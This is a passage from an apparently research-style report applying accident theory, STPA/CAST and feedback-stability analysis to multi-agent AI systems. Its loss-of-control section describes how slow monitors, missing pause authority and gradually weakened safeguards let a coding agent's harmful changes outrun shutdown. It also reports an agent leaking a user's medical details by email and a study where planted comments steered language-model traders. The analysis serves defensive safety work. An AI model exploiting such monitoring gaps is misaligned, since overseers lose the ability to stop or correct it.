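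Whether any part failed depends partly on what counts as a part. Perrow's list of things that can fail includes designs and procedures, so he could have called the missing check on the total a design failure. RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary on an aviation accident, similarly suggests that an interface between parts can count as a part. It is more precise to say that every agent met its own specification but the system violated a requirement than that no part failed. An investigator can verify this against the written instructions without deciding whether a missing check is a broken part.

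Perrow probably wouldn't have called the cap failure a normal accident, because anyone who added up two payments of $25 could have foreseen it. His definition became quite strict. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) counts an accident as normal only if everyone was trying very hard to be safe, and it excludes the Chernobyl and Fukushima nuclear disasters because of management failures.

### The two properties in a system of agents

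Perrow's properties would be more useful if developers could measure them. The following features are reasonable ways to do so, although irreversible actions are not on his list.

| Property | Feature of the agent system | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Hidden dependencies | Share of the dependencies found in reruns that the design documents omit |
| Complexity | Shared models | How often two agents make the same error, compared with chance |
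| Complexity | Shared records | Number of agents that write to a record on which others rely |
| Tight coupling | Speed | Number of actions an agent can take before anyone can intervene |
| Tight coupling | Lack of slack | Share of runs with too little time or budget for one more check |
| Tight coupling | Irreversible actions | Share of actions that nobody can undo |

A second agent can be much less useful as a check when it runs on the same model as the first. Suppose a worker and a verifier are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases. If they share a model and are both wrong in 8% of cases, the verifier can catch at most a fifth of the worker's errors.

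How fast agents act matters relative to how fast whoever monitors them can respond. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to model a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. They question whether the company's 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast the agents act. An agent that made one change a minute could make 30 changes in that time.

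The customer-service agents in *EAIR* had very little slack, because checking a customer's payment history took most of the time they usually had. An investigator could measure that slack before any breach occurred.

In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) propose measuring, among other things, how long an error takes to reach half the agents and what share of outputs have a rationale that nobody can reconstruct from the logs. They haven't yet tested these measures in experiments.

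### Perrow in the literature on AI

Several recent papers on AI cite Perrow, mostly to support an argument by analogy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) uses his theory to explain how decisions that each seem reasonable can combine to make an organisation unsafe, but cautions that applying the theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026) goes further, citing Perrow for the view that catastrophic failure is inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. It mainly argues that AI developers have come to accept unsafe practices because no disaster has followed so far. This idea comes from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Perrow did not consider that disaster a true system accident because he thought it was clearly avoidable. Enforcing existing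 safety rules could prevent an accident caused by careless developers, but a normal accident could happen even if everyone followed the rules.

*Unsafe at any AUC*, a July 2026 paper on responsible AI, argues that many accidents happen while everything works as intended. It criticises approaches that leave safety to front-line developers or consumers.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) identifies "strong coupling" as a risk in multi-agent systems, meaning that agents are so similar, and trust one another so much, that harmful behaviour spreads among them. This differs from Perrow's tight coupling, which could be loosened by adding time between steps. Strongly coupled agents might use that time to agree with one another.

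These works make it plausible that the theory is relevant to AI, but they don't test its prediction. To test it, researchers would have to score many agent systems on both properties in advance and then compare how often the systems failed.

### Whether the theory can be tested

Even for industrial systems, the properties are hard to measure. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise Perrow for defining them vaguely and for giving a whole industry one position on the chart, although plants in the same industry can differ greatly in design.

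Leveson and colleagues also argue that the chart doesn't match accident rates. Nuclear weapons and aircraft rank high on both properties, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and commercial flights are very safe. Mining ranks fairly low but is dangerous. They also cite chemical plants as a dangerous kind of manufacturing, but that example is weaker because Perrow listed them separately from manufacturing, among the complex systems.

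Perrow's partial answer to the mining example is that the theory covers only accidents caused by unexpected interactions. Most mining accidents result from a component failing and are preventable. This answer is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to refute. A low accident rate doesn't count against the theory because normal accidents are rare, and neither does a high rate if most of the accidents were preventable. Bourrier (2011) observes that the theory applies to very few accidents.

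Perrow's scheme also risks being circular. In a passage that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admits that he may have judged some systems' complexity and coupling partly from how often they had accidents. He recommended testing the scheme on new systems with more rigorous concepts. In 2001, he cited a study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties and, in his view, supported the theory. The study shows that the properties can be measured, at least within one industry.

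### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems safely, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attributed the good records to having technical expertise, giving safety a high priority and constantly learning from problems. If they are right, accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are not inevitable.

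Dulac and colleagues doubt that these were the right systems to study. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the handoffs between them and keep aircraft far apart, so they usually have time to correct mistakes. The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when crews could delay landings. The high-reliability researchers themselves described staff who knew almost everything technical about their work, which is hard to reconcile with interactive complexity. The good safety records therefore seem to support Perrow's view that loose coupling helps.

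Perrow also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who compared both theories with accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons and found high-reliability theory inadequate. This evidence is less decisive because, as Leveson and colleagues note, a near miss could mean that people were lucky or that the safeguards worked.

The two sides also disagree about who should be in control. Perrow argued that tight coupling calls for central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity calls for local control, because only people close to the problem can understand it. He thought having both was difficult, perhaps impossible. A similar problem arises when an orchestrator is responsible for the whole task but receives only summaries of the specialists' work.

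### Whether accidents are inevitable

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whose model treats accidents as failures of control, agrees with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling increase risk, but she and her colleagues reject the conclusion that this makes accidents inevitable. They argue that Perrow mainly considered redundancy (backup parts), although engineers can also remove a hazard, separate the parts or install an interlock that blocks a dangerous action.

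These measures don't require anyone to predict every accident. In Dulac and colleagues' example, a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without knowing every way it might sink. Similarly, the repaired payment system in *EAIR* can prevent a breach no matter which agents pay or in what order.

This is a strong objection to the claim that nothing can be done, but Perrow's later position was more moderate. He recommended abandoning some systems with catastrophic potential, scaling them back, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. He also favoured modules that keep a failure from spreading. He conceded that the many small computer failures at the start of 2000 had stayed isolated, which suggested that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

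The remaining disagreement is largely about the drawbacks of looser coupling. Complex, tightly coupled designs are often more efficient, and Perrow doubted that companies would give this up. Looser coupling can also make a system less safe because, as Perrow noted, it muffles warnings. For example, news of the similar accident in Ohio never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Agents that share fewer records will spread fewer errors, but they may also miss one another's corrections.

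### Why the theory doesn't identify a repair

Perrow attributes normal accidents to the complexity and coupling of a system's design. His theory can help a company decide whether to build a system and how to arrange it. It is less helpful after a particular incident, because both properties were also present every time the system worked. Perrow similarly criticized investigators who blame two conditions found at an accident without checking whether other plants had the same conditions and no accident.

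At Three Mile Island, engineers could have made the valve indicator show the valve's true position or added a gauge for the water in the core. The plant's steam generators took two or three minutes to boil dry, and engineers could have chosen ones that took longer. Each change addresses complexity or coupling, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one to another.

A badly chosen fix can create a new problem. After the accident, the manufacturer told operators to keep the emergency water running. According to Perrow, doing so proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and the instructions went back to nearly what they had been.

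A company that exceeded its compensation cap would face the same difficulty. It could check the total, delay payments, give each agent a separate budget or let fewer agents pay. Each option would reduce the coupling or limit its effects, but they would affect customers differently. To choose, the company would need to know who or what can stop a payment, and what information they have when they do.

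## Control-structure analysis of agent systems

A map of the controls in a system can help a company choose between possible repairs. Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), relies on such maps. In this model, accidents happen because nothing adequately enforced a limit on the system's behavior. The reason may be a broken part or an unsafe interaction between components, "none of which may have failed" (Leveson and Thomas, *STPA Handbook*, 2018).

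Engineers apply the model with two methods. They use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards before an accident and CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to explain an accident afterward.

### Accidents without a broken part

One of the handbook's examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them off immediately after landing. Sensors in the legs signalled the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded in flight. The software requirements didn't mention this, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running yet. But the software engineers had set it to start early to spread out the processor's work. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

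In another example, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry and turned off the engines, the ferry's motion triggered the devices. Nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson and Thomas attribute such problems to flaws in how people engineered the system. This explanation fits the lander well, since one project was responsible for both the legs and the software. It is harder to apply to the ferry, because the rental company and the ferry operator had no shared design process. Departments that each deploy their own AI agent could easily lack one too.

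STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its information about the state of the process. The lander's software worked as written, but its process model recorded a landing that had not happened.

Missing feedback can also make a sound component look faulty. A flight simulator at the University of Graz had the same pedals as the real aircraft, but they kept breaking. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked harder and for longer than they needed to. The best solution was to add the missing movement to the software, rather than retrain the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

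### Step one: losses and hazards

STPA has four steps, and the compensation cap example is simple enough to work through all of them. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, which can be anything stakeholders find unacceptable. They then list the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst case.

| Loss | Hazard |
|---|---|
| L-1: The company gives away more than it agreed to | H-1: A customer's total credits exceed $40 |
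| L-2: A customer with a justified complaint gets no remedy | H-2: The agents leave a justified complaint unresolved |

Without L-2, a system that never paid anyone would count as perfectly safe.

A hazard has to describe the whole system, so stating it as "Retention pays too much" would be a mistake. That would treat one component as the cause before the analysis had begun, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming components at this stage makes other causes easy to overlook.

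Reversing H-1 gives the safety constraint that a customer's total credits must not exceed $40. If the total does exceed $40, a second constraint requires the company to detect this and prevent further credits. Neither constraint specifies how the company should meet it, because choosing a solution this early might rule out better ones.

### Step two: the control structure

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who can constrain whom, through what actions and with what feedback. Suppose the company's managers receive a monthly report on credits, and the payment software rejects any single payment above $25.

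| Controller | Control action | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the agents' limits and the cap | Monthly spending on credits |
| Support, Retention and Billing | Pay a credit | The customer's complaint and confirmation of the agent's own payment |
| Payment software | Carry out or reject a payment | The amount and the agent's limit |

The table shows the main problem. The agents and the payment software can stop a payment but don't receive the customer's total. The managers could work out the total from their records, but only after the payment has gone through.

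The three agents act in parallel on the same account, and none controls the others. Leveson and Thomas note that this arrangement lets controllers act quickly and independently, but that each may make wrong assumptions about what the others are doing or leave a shared responsibility to them.

A control structure can reveal gaps that a message dependency graph misses, because analysts check whether each controller gets the feedback its responsibilities require. For example, a controller that must keep the total within $40 needs to know the total, so analysts can see that this feedback is missing even though no message ever carried it.

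### Step three: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Analysts consider four ways in which this can happen.

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Support pays nothing for a justified complaint, although the customer has received no credit | H-2 |
| Given | Retention pays $25 when the customer has already received more than $15 | H-1 |
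| Too early, too late or out of order | Billing pays $20 before a $25 payment from Support has reached the customer's record | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A monthly credit continues after the total has reached $40 | H-1 |

The last type applies only to actions that have a duration, so a single payment can't be unsafe in this way.

The context is essential because a $25 payment is usually harmless. A payment is unsafe when *c* + *p* > 40, where *c* is the amount the customer has already received and *p* is the new payment.

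With this condition, an analyst can call Retention's payment unsafe without calling it a mistake. The condition also applies to every agent equally, so the analyst doesn't need a tie-break to decide whose payment to blame.

### Step four: loss scenarios

Finally, the analysts work out why an unsafe action might happen and how the system could carry out a safe action wrongly. The table compares four such scenarios with three possible repairs.

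| Scenario | Field for earlier credits on the handoff form | Instruction to look up the total | Check in the payment software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention has no information about Support's payment | Helps if Support hands the customer over | Helps if Retention follows it | Prevents the breach |
| Support and Retention both look up the total, see $0 and pay $25 | No help | No help | Prevents the breach |
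| An agent sees the total but has no information about the cap | No help | Helps if it also states the cap | Prevents the breach |
| After a $25 credit, Retention safely pays $15, but a network error makes the software send it twice | No help | No help | Prevents the breach if each attempt is checked |

The third scenario is realistic. In *EAIR*, the agents whose payments broke the cap could often see the customer's earlier credits.

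The scenarios point to a missing control, because no controller has access to the running total before a payment commits. Asking the agents to check the total isn't enough. As the second scenario shows, two agents can both check properly and still exceed the cap if neither payment is on record at the time.

The constraint on the payment software should therefore be that it accepts a payment only if *c* + *p* ≤ 40, where *c* includes every payment it has already accepted for that customer. It must check the sum and record the payment as a single operation, so that it cannot accept another payment in between.

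This removes the hazard, provided that every credit goes through this software and each customer has only one record. The total starts at zero. The software accepts a payment only if the new total would be $40 or less, and a rejected payment leaves the total unchanged. The total can therefore never exceed $40, regardless of how many agents there are, which models they use or when they pay. A manager who paid a credit by hand could still break the cap.

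In version two, the software would accept Support's $25, then reject Retention's $25 and Billing's $20. The customer would receive $25, although the cap allows another $15. To avoid H-2, the software should show the agents how much is left, and someone with more authority should handle complaints that deserve more than the remaining amount.

Ma and colleagues tested nearly the same repair in *EAIR* after seeing breaches. STPA could have led the company to this repair before the first customer complained, and it gives a reason to put the check in the payment software instead of on a form.

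### CAST: working upward from an accident

CAST uses the same ideas after an accident. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* applies it to a June 2014 explosion at a Dutch chemical plant. Investigators first draw the control structure as it was at the time. Then they start with the physical process at the bottom and identify what failed or interacted unsafely and why the existing safeguards didn't work.

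Analysts then move up through the controllers. For each one, they record its responsibilities, its unsafe actions or omissions, and the reasons for them, such as a wrong process model or pressure to work quickly. They also look at communication between controllers, safety culture and changes over time. The recommendations often address missing feedback.

The analysis of version two would begin with the $70 total and the $25 limit on each payment, which worked as designed but couldn't prevent the breach. At the next level up, investigators would find that no agent received the total or was responsible for monitoring it. They would then ask why the managers set three separate limits. The managers may have believed that customers rarely dealt with more than one agent. The monthly report contained only overall spending, so it wouldn't have corrected this belief.

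Leveson advises investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person who took it, because most people don't intend to cause an accident. For an AI agent, investigators can ask which instructions and information made the action likely. They can test their answer by changing the input and rerunning the agent, which is rarely possible with a person.

CAST differs sharply from the search for a decisive error. Leveson observes that investigators usually find a "root cause" by following the events backwards until they reach one they can label as such. In STAMP, every accident has the same root cause, an inadequate control structure. This is close to true by definition, since an adequate structure would have prevented the accident, so the useful part of the analysis is the list of specific weaknesses in the structure.

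### Enforceable rules for a calendar agent

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use an adapted version of STPA to derive rules that software can enforce. In their example, an agent resolves calendar conflicts using tools that list events, update an event and send an email. A user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends a colleague an email that reveals the reason, although no attacker is involved and each tool works as intended.

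The researchers list the people affected, what each of them values, and the losses that would follow if the agent didn't respect those values. The user values privacy and the other attendees value prompt notice, which leads to two requirements and then to two precise rules:

1. Event details are private to the people attending, and so is any information derived from them. An email must leave out anything private to someone other than its recipient, unless the user has explicitly allowed it.
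2. After every update to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each attendee.

The first rule restricts the flow of data, and the second restricts the order of tool calls. Separate software would intercept each call and enforce the rules, so safety wouldn't depend on the agent choosing to follow them. The software could block a call, require one, allow one without confirmation, or ask the user to confirm one.

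The software can apply the privacy rule only if it can identify private data. The Model Context Protocol makes descriptions of a tool's data optional, so Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels for what each tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output.

They checked the approach in Alloy, a language for building logical models of software. Its analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people.

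This is stronger evidence than a set of successful test runs, because the analyser covered every sequence within its limits. But it checked a model of the system, and the software to enforce the rules on real agents was still only planned. The result also depends on the labels being correct. If a tool labelled a medical appointment as public, the software could follow every rule and still reveal the appointment.

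Checking which sequences remain possible is useful because safety rules can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as a conservative option, blocking all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. The agent probably has to list events to find a scheduling conflict, so this would also block the notifications that the second rule requires.

Rules on the order of one agent's tool calls wouldn't be enough to enforce the compensation cap, because different agents could pay the same customer at the same time. The rule has to cover all payments to a customer's account, whichever agent makes them.

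### Missing and slow controllers at an AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to their generic AI company, where a coding agent changes the company's own software. They were concerned that people could become unable to limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

One of the related methods, STECA, looks for gaps in a written description of how a system should work. The researchers compiled their description from AI companies' published safety frameworks and other public documents. Four control actions had no named controller:

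- maintaining the policies on what agents may access
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the agent's work
- reporting incidents

The documents also named someone who could expand the use of an AI system before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it.

These are gaps in public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may have people in these roles without saying so. Even so, if outsiders can't tell who has the authority to pause a system, they can't check whether that person gets the information needed to use that authority.

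The STPA analysis has three controllers: the company's safety and security staff, a software engineer and the coding agent itself. One unsafe control action is a shutdown command that comes after the agent has produced harmful output. The staff might notice the problem in time but take too long to approve the command, or they might receive the warning late.

A shutdown works only if detecting the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision together take less time than the harm takes to occur. Suppose a warning takes 30 minutes, the decision takes 10 and the harm occurs after 20. The shutdown would fail even if the monitor gave the right warning and everyone followed the procedure. A more accurate monitor wouldn't help unless it was also faster.

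The public documents describe monitors that examine an agent's work after a session has ended, so a warning may arrive when a reviewer has already accepted the code.

The third method, FRAM, looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might gradually allow more exceptions to its access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave its review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision might be sensible, but together they could weaken several safeguards at once, so a control structure that was adequate when the company drew it might not stay adequate. The researchers had no operational data to test whether this happens in practice.

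Neither Doshi and colleagues nor Carlucci and colleagues analyse several AI agents acting in parallel. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, offer prompts for finding AI-related causes in a simple control loop. They list systems with several AI agents and systems without a single controller among the cases they have not yet fully addressed. The compensation cap example has several AI agents and no single controller. STPA handles it well, but the example is small and has an obvious limit to enforce.

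### How much depends on the analyst

Two analysts may draw different control structures for the same system. In the cap example, one might treat the payment software as a controller that can reject payments, while another treats it as a channel that carries out the agents' decisions. The second analyst could easily focus on the agents' instructions and overlook the most reliable repair, which is to have the software reject payments that would exceed the cap.

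Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards from the same documents. They regard this as normal for such methods, which make an analyst's judgements open to inspection but don't remove them. Leveson and Thomas argue that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect. If an analyst mislabels a command as feedback, for example, the analyst should still find the same problem when considering missing or late feedback. This argument is reasonable for a mislabelled connection, but it doesn't help if the analyst leaves out a controller.

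In independent research, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared CAST with two other systems-based methods and found no meaningful difference in how consistently analysts reproduced their own earlier results (*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*). They conclude in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* that such methods need more research before people can use them with confidence.

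Language models may speed up the analysis but also introduce problems. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to suggest loss scenarios and another to group them, and they warn that this may have affected which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses language models for this kind of analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

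### No probabilities, shares or proof of completeness

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, and neither STPA nor CAST divides a harm among the agents. The analysis of the cap shows that simultaneous payments are possible, but not how often they would happen. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their hazards because they had no data on how often the underlying events occur or how serious the results would be.

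Leveson and Thomas defend STPA's lack of probabilities by arguing that software and people don't fail at random as mechanical parts do. This argument is weaker for language-model agents, whose output often varies between runs with the same input. A company can run its agents many times and count the breaches, as Ma and colleagues did. It would make sense to use STPA to find the scenarios and repeated runs to estimate how often they occur, although the estimates would apply only to conditions similar to the tests.

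The handbook describes the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete", meaning that every unsafe control action fits one of them. Analysts can still miss hazards, controllers or contexts. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that assessing whether any method finds all the causes of a hazard is generally difficult. One way to check is to compare an analysis with the problems that people report over the system's lifetime, but few AI agent systems have been in use long enough for that.

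### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that, in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, with much less time and money. Both are leading proponents of the method, and they support these strong claims mainly by citing presentations at MIT's own workshops on STAMP and STPA.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested part of this at the University of Stuttgart. They had 21 students analyse the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students used STPA and two older methods: fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, and failure modes and effects analysis, which works forwards from the ways each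 component could fail.

The students identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA but needed more time, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost. Experienced engineers might be faster. The experiment measured effectiveness by the number of requirements, so it doesn't show that the additional ones were important.

In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared STPA with three other systems-based methods, including FRAM. STPA matched a benchmark analysis best overall, with the highest share of correctly identified risks. But a different analyst applied each method, so the result might reflect the analyst's skill as much as the method.

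Older methods can also represent some joint causes. A fault tree identifies the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause an accident, which in version two of the cap would be the three pairs of payments. But an analyst who looks only for failures would have no reason to include payments that the company allowed. STPA's advantage here is that the analyst considers permitted actions in context, which a careful user of fault trees could also do.

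The Joint Research Centre (2018), the European Commission's research service, published notes from an exercise in which analysts applied several methods, including CAST, to the Moerdijk explosion. Leveson wrote that CAST had provided much more useful information than other methods in dozens of earlier evaluations. Two of the other analysts asked for proof. One of them accepted that CAST can give a broader analysis, but found the accident easier to understand from the other methods' diagrams.

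Leveson herself lists the length of the results as a disadvantage. She recalls that some members of the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised a CAST analysis of an airliner crash in San Francisco for producing so many recommendations. A developer with a long list of missing controls would have a similar problem, because the list alone wouldn't show which one to add first.

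## Feedback loops between agents and their stability

A control structure shows what feedback each agent receives, but not how strongly the agent reacts to it. That strength matters most in a feedback loop, where each agent's output affects the other's next input. A small disturbance, such as one unusually large order, then comes back to the agent that started it. In some loops the disturbance fades, and in others it grows until it reaches a limit or somebody intervenes.

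### Loop gain

Suppose the manufacturer's forecasting and procurement agents work in a loop. The forecasting agent treats rising orders as a sign of rising demand, so it raises its forecast by 0.9 units for every extra unit ordered. The procurement agent keeps a safety margin, so it orders 1.2 extra units for every extra unit forecast. These numbers are the agents' gains, meaning the change in output divided by the change in input.

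The loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip round the loop, here 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. An accidental order for 100 extra units raises the forecast by 90, which raises the next order by 108. The disturbance grows 8% per trip and about tenfold in 30 trips. A small change to either agent makes the loop stable.

| Forecasting gain | Procurement gain | Loop gain | Extra units ordered after 30 trips |
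|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 1,006 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 74 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 29 |

A stable loop can still magnify a recurring disturbance. If the disturbance adds 100 units on every trip around the loop and the loop gain is L, the extra order settles at 100/(1 − L). That is 2,500 units when L is 0.96 and 10,000 when L is 0.99, so a company should aim for a loop gain well below 1.

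### Equal sensitivity to both gains

It is tempting to blame the procurement agent, because only its gain is above 1. The mathematics doesn't support this. If the gains are a and b, then L = ab, and for small changes

ΔL/L ≈ Δa/a + Δb/b.

Changing either gain by the same percentage therefore has the same effect. Cutting either one by 10% lowers the loop gain to 0.972. As the table shows, subtracting 0.1 from the smaller gain helps more than subtracting it from the larger one, because 0.1 is a larger percentage of 0.9 than of 1.2.

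Which agent has the larger gain also depends on how the forecast is measured. If the forecast is in dollars and each unit costs $2, the forecasting agent's gain becomes 1.8 and the procurement agent's becomes 0.6. The forecasting agent now has the larger gain, but the loop gain is still 1.08.

To fault one agent, an investigator needs a standard for how strongly it should have responded, such as an instruction to keep the safety margin below 10%. Without such a standard, the company can reasonably change whichever agent is cheaper to change.

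### More than two agents

For a larger group, engineers put the gains in a matrix G, whose entry gᵢⱼ is how strongly agent i responds to agent j. If xₜ lists the disturbances in all the agents' outputs at step t, then xₜ₊₁ = Gxₜ. The long-run growth factor per step is the spectral radius ρ(G), the largest absolute value among G's eigenvalues. All disturbances die out if ρ(G) is below 1, and some grow if it is above 1. For the two agents above, ρ(G) is √1.08, or about 1.04, because a round trip takes two steps.

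Testing agents in pairs can miss instability in the whole system. Suppose each of three agents responds to each of the other two with a gain of 0.6. The loop between any two agents has a gain of only 0.36, and a loop through all three has a gain of 0.216. But if all three outputs rise by 10, each of the other two adds 6 to an agent's output, so all three rise by 12 at the next step. The spectral radius of the gain matrix is 1.2, which makes the system unstable. Removing any one agent would lower it to 0.6 and make the system stable.

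A large gain can also be harmless. An agent that only writes reports about the others could have a gain of 5 without affecting stability if nobody acts on its reports.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies this kind of model to the spread of false claims. Its matrix reflects how likely agents are to adopt one another's claims, and another term represents newly invented ones. The model is stable if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1, even though agents keep adding new false claims.

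### The small-gain theorem

These calculations assume that doubling a disturbance doubles the response. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, developed conditions for stability that don't start from this assumption. The best known is the small-gain theorem. Lecture notes from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, define a system's gain γ(S) as the largest possible ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input. For two systems in a loop, the theorem then has two conditions:

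1. Each system is stable on its own, so that its gain is finite.
2. γ(S₁) · γ(S₂) < 1.

If both hold, the loop is stable, meaning that limited disturbances from outside have limited effects. The proof follows a signal once round the loop. If r₁ and r₂ are the outside disturbances and e₁ is the total input to the first system, then

‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖r₁‖ + γ(S₂)‖r₂‖) / (1 − γ(S₁)γ(S₂)),

where the bars denote a signal's size. The denominator is the same 1 − L that determined the manufacturer's extra order.

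The theorem uses the worst-case gain, so an average over typical runs can't establish that the second condition holds. A loop that fails the test may also still be stable. In an example from KTH (2010), one component has a gain of 2, so the theorem guarantees stability only if the other's gain is below 0.5. But if the other component opposes the disturbance in proportion to its size, the loop is stable at any gain.

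*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extended the theorem to any number of systems. Again, each system must be stable on its own. The other condition, apart from a safety margin, is that any combination of disturbances must shrink in at least one system. The three agents with gains of 0.6 fail this condition because a disturbance of 10 in each agent grows to 12 in each. When the gains are linear, the condition is equivalent to a spectral radius below 1, as *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) also shows.

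### Delay

In the manufacturer's loop, each agent reinforces the disturbance, and a delay only slows the growth. The extra order grows tenfold in a month if a trip around the loop takes a day, and in half an hour if it takes a minute. In corrective loops, where an agent acts to close a gap, a delay can make a stable system unstable.

Suppose a purchasing agent is short of 100 units. In each round, it adds 1.2 times the current shortage to its normal order, or subtracts 1.2 times the current surplus. The table shows the shortage over time, with negative numbers for a surplus.

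| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods arrive by the next round | 100 | −20 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goods arrive one round later | 100 | 100 | −20 | −140 | −116 | 52 | 191 |
| One round later, but the agent counts goods on the way | 100 | 100 | −20 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent orders 120 extra units, is still 100 short in the next round, and orders another 120. The swings then grow by about 10% per round. With prompt delivery, this kind of agent is stable as long as it orders less than 2 times the shortage. The limit falls to 1 with one round of delay and to about 0.62 with two. Counting the goods already on the way solves the problem without making the agent less responsive.

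### A simulated market of language-model traders

A financial market can be a corrective loop, because traders who buy when the price is too low push it back up. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for one asset. Language-model traders, all running on the same model, traded alongside "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language-model traders increased.

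The researchers also measured something close to a gain, the gap sensitivity λ, which is how many more units a trader orders for each extra dollar between price and value. In the simulation, the price moves each round by δ times the average net order, where δ is higher in a market with little trading. If every trader is a language model that responds in proportion to the gap, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − δλ, so the loop is stable only if δ is below 2/λ.

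| Model | Gap sensitivity λ | Average remaining price error | Highest stable δ (2/λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 1.74 |

The values in the last column are calculated from the published slopes, not tested, and they ignore the traders' limits on cash and stock. They suggest that the model with the most accurate prices would be the first to destabilise a thinner market. Whether a gain is too high depends on both the trader and the market.

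Ross and colleagues mainly studied whether traders make the same errors. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's behaviour that the gap explained. The remaining behaviour was more similar between more capable models, whether or not they came from the same company. Averaging across models does not remove such shared errors. A single model's remaining behaviour had a variance of 0.021, and the researchers calculated that averaging over any number of models would leave at least 0.010. The evidence is weaker than the 21 pairs they compared might suggest, because those pairs came from only seven models.

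In another experiment, every trader received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the price error reached five to seven times its level when all were noise traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

This failure is serious, but the loop may still be stable. If traders believe a false value, they can steer the price towards it and keep it there, and about half of their later corrections will then point away from the true value. Such a market could pass a stability test. The study also doesn't directly show that better models make markets riskier, because it measured the link between capability and similarity outside the market simulation.

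### Orders that swing more at each stage

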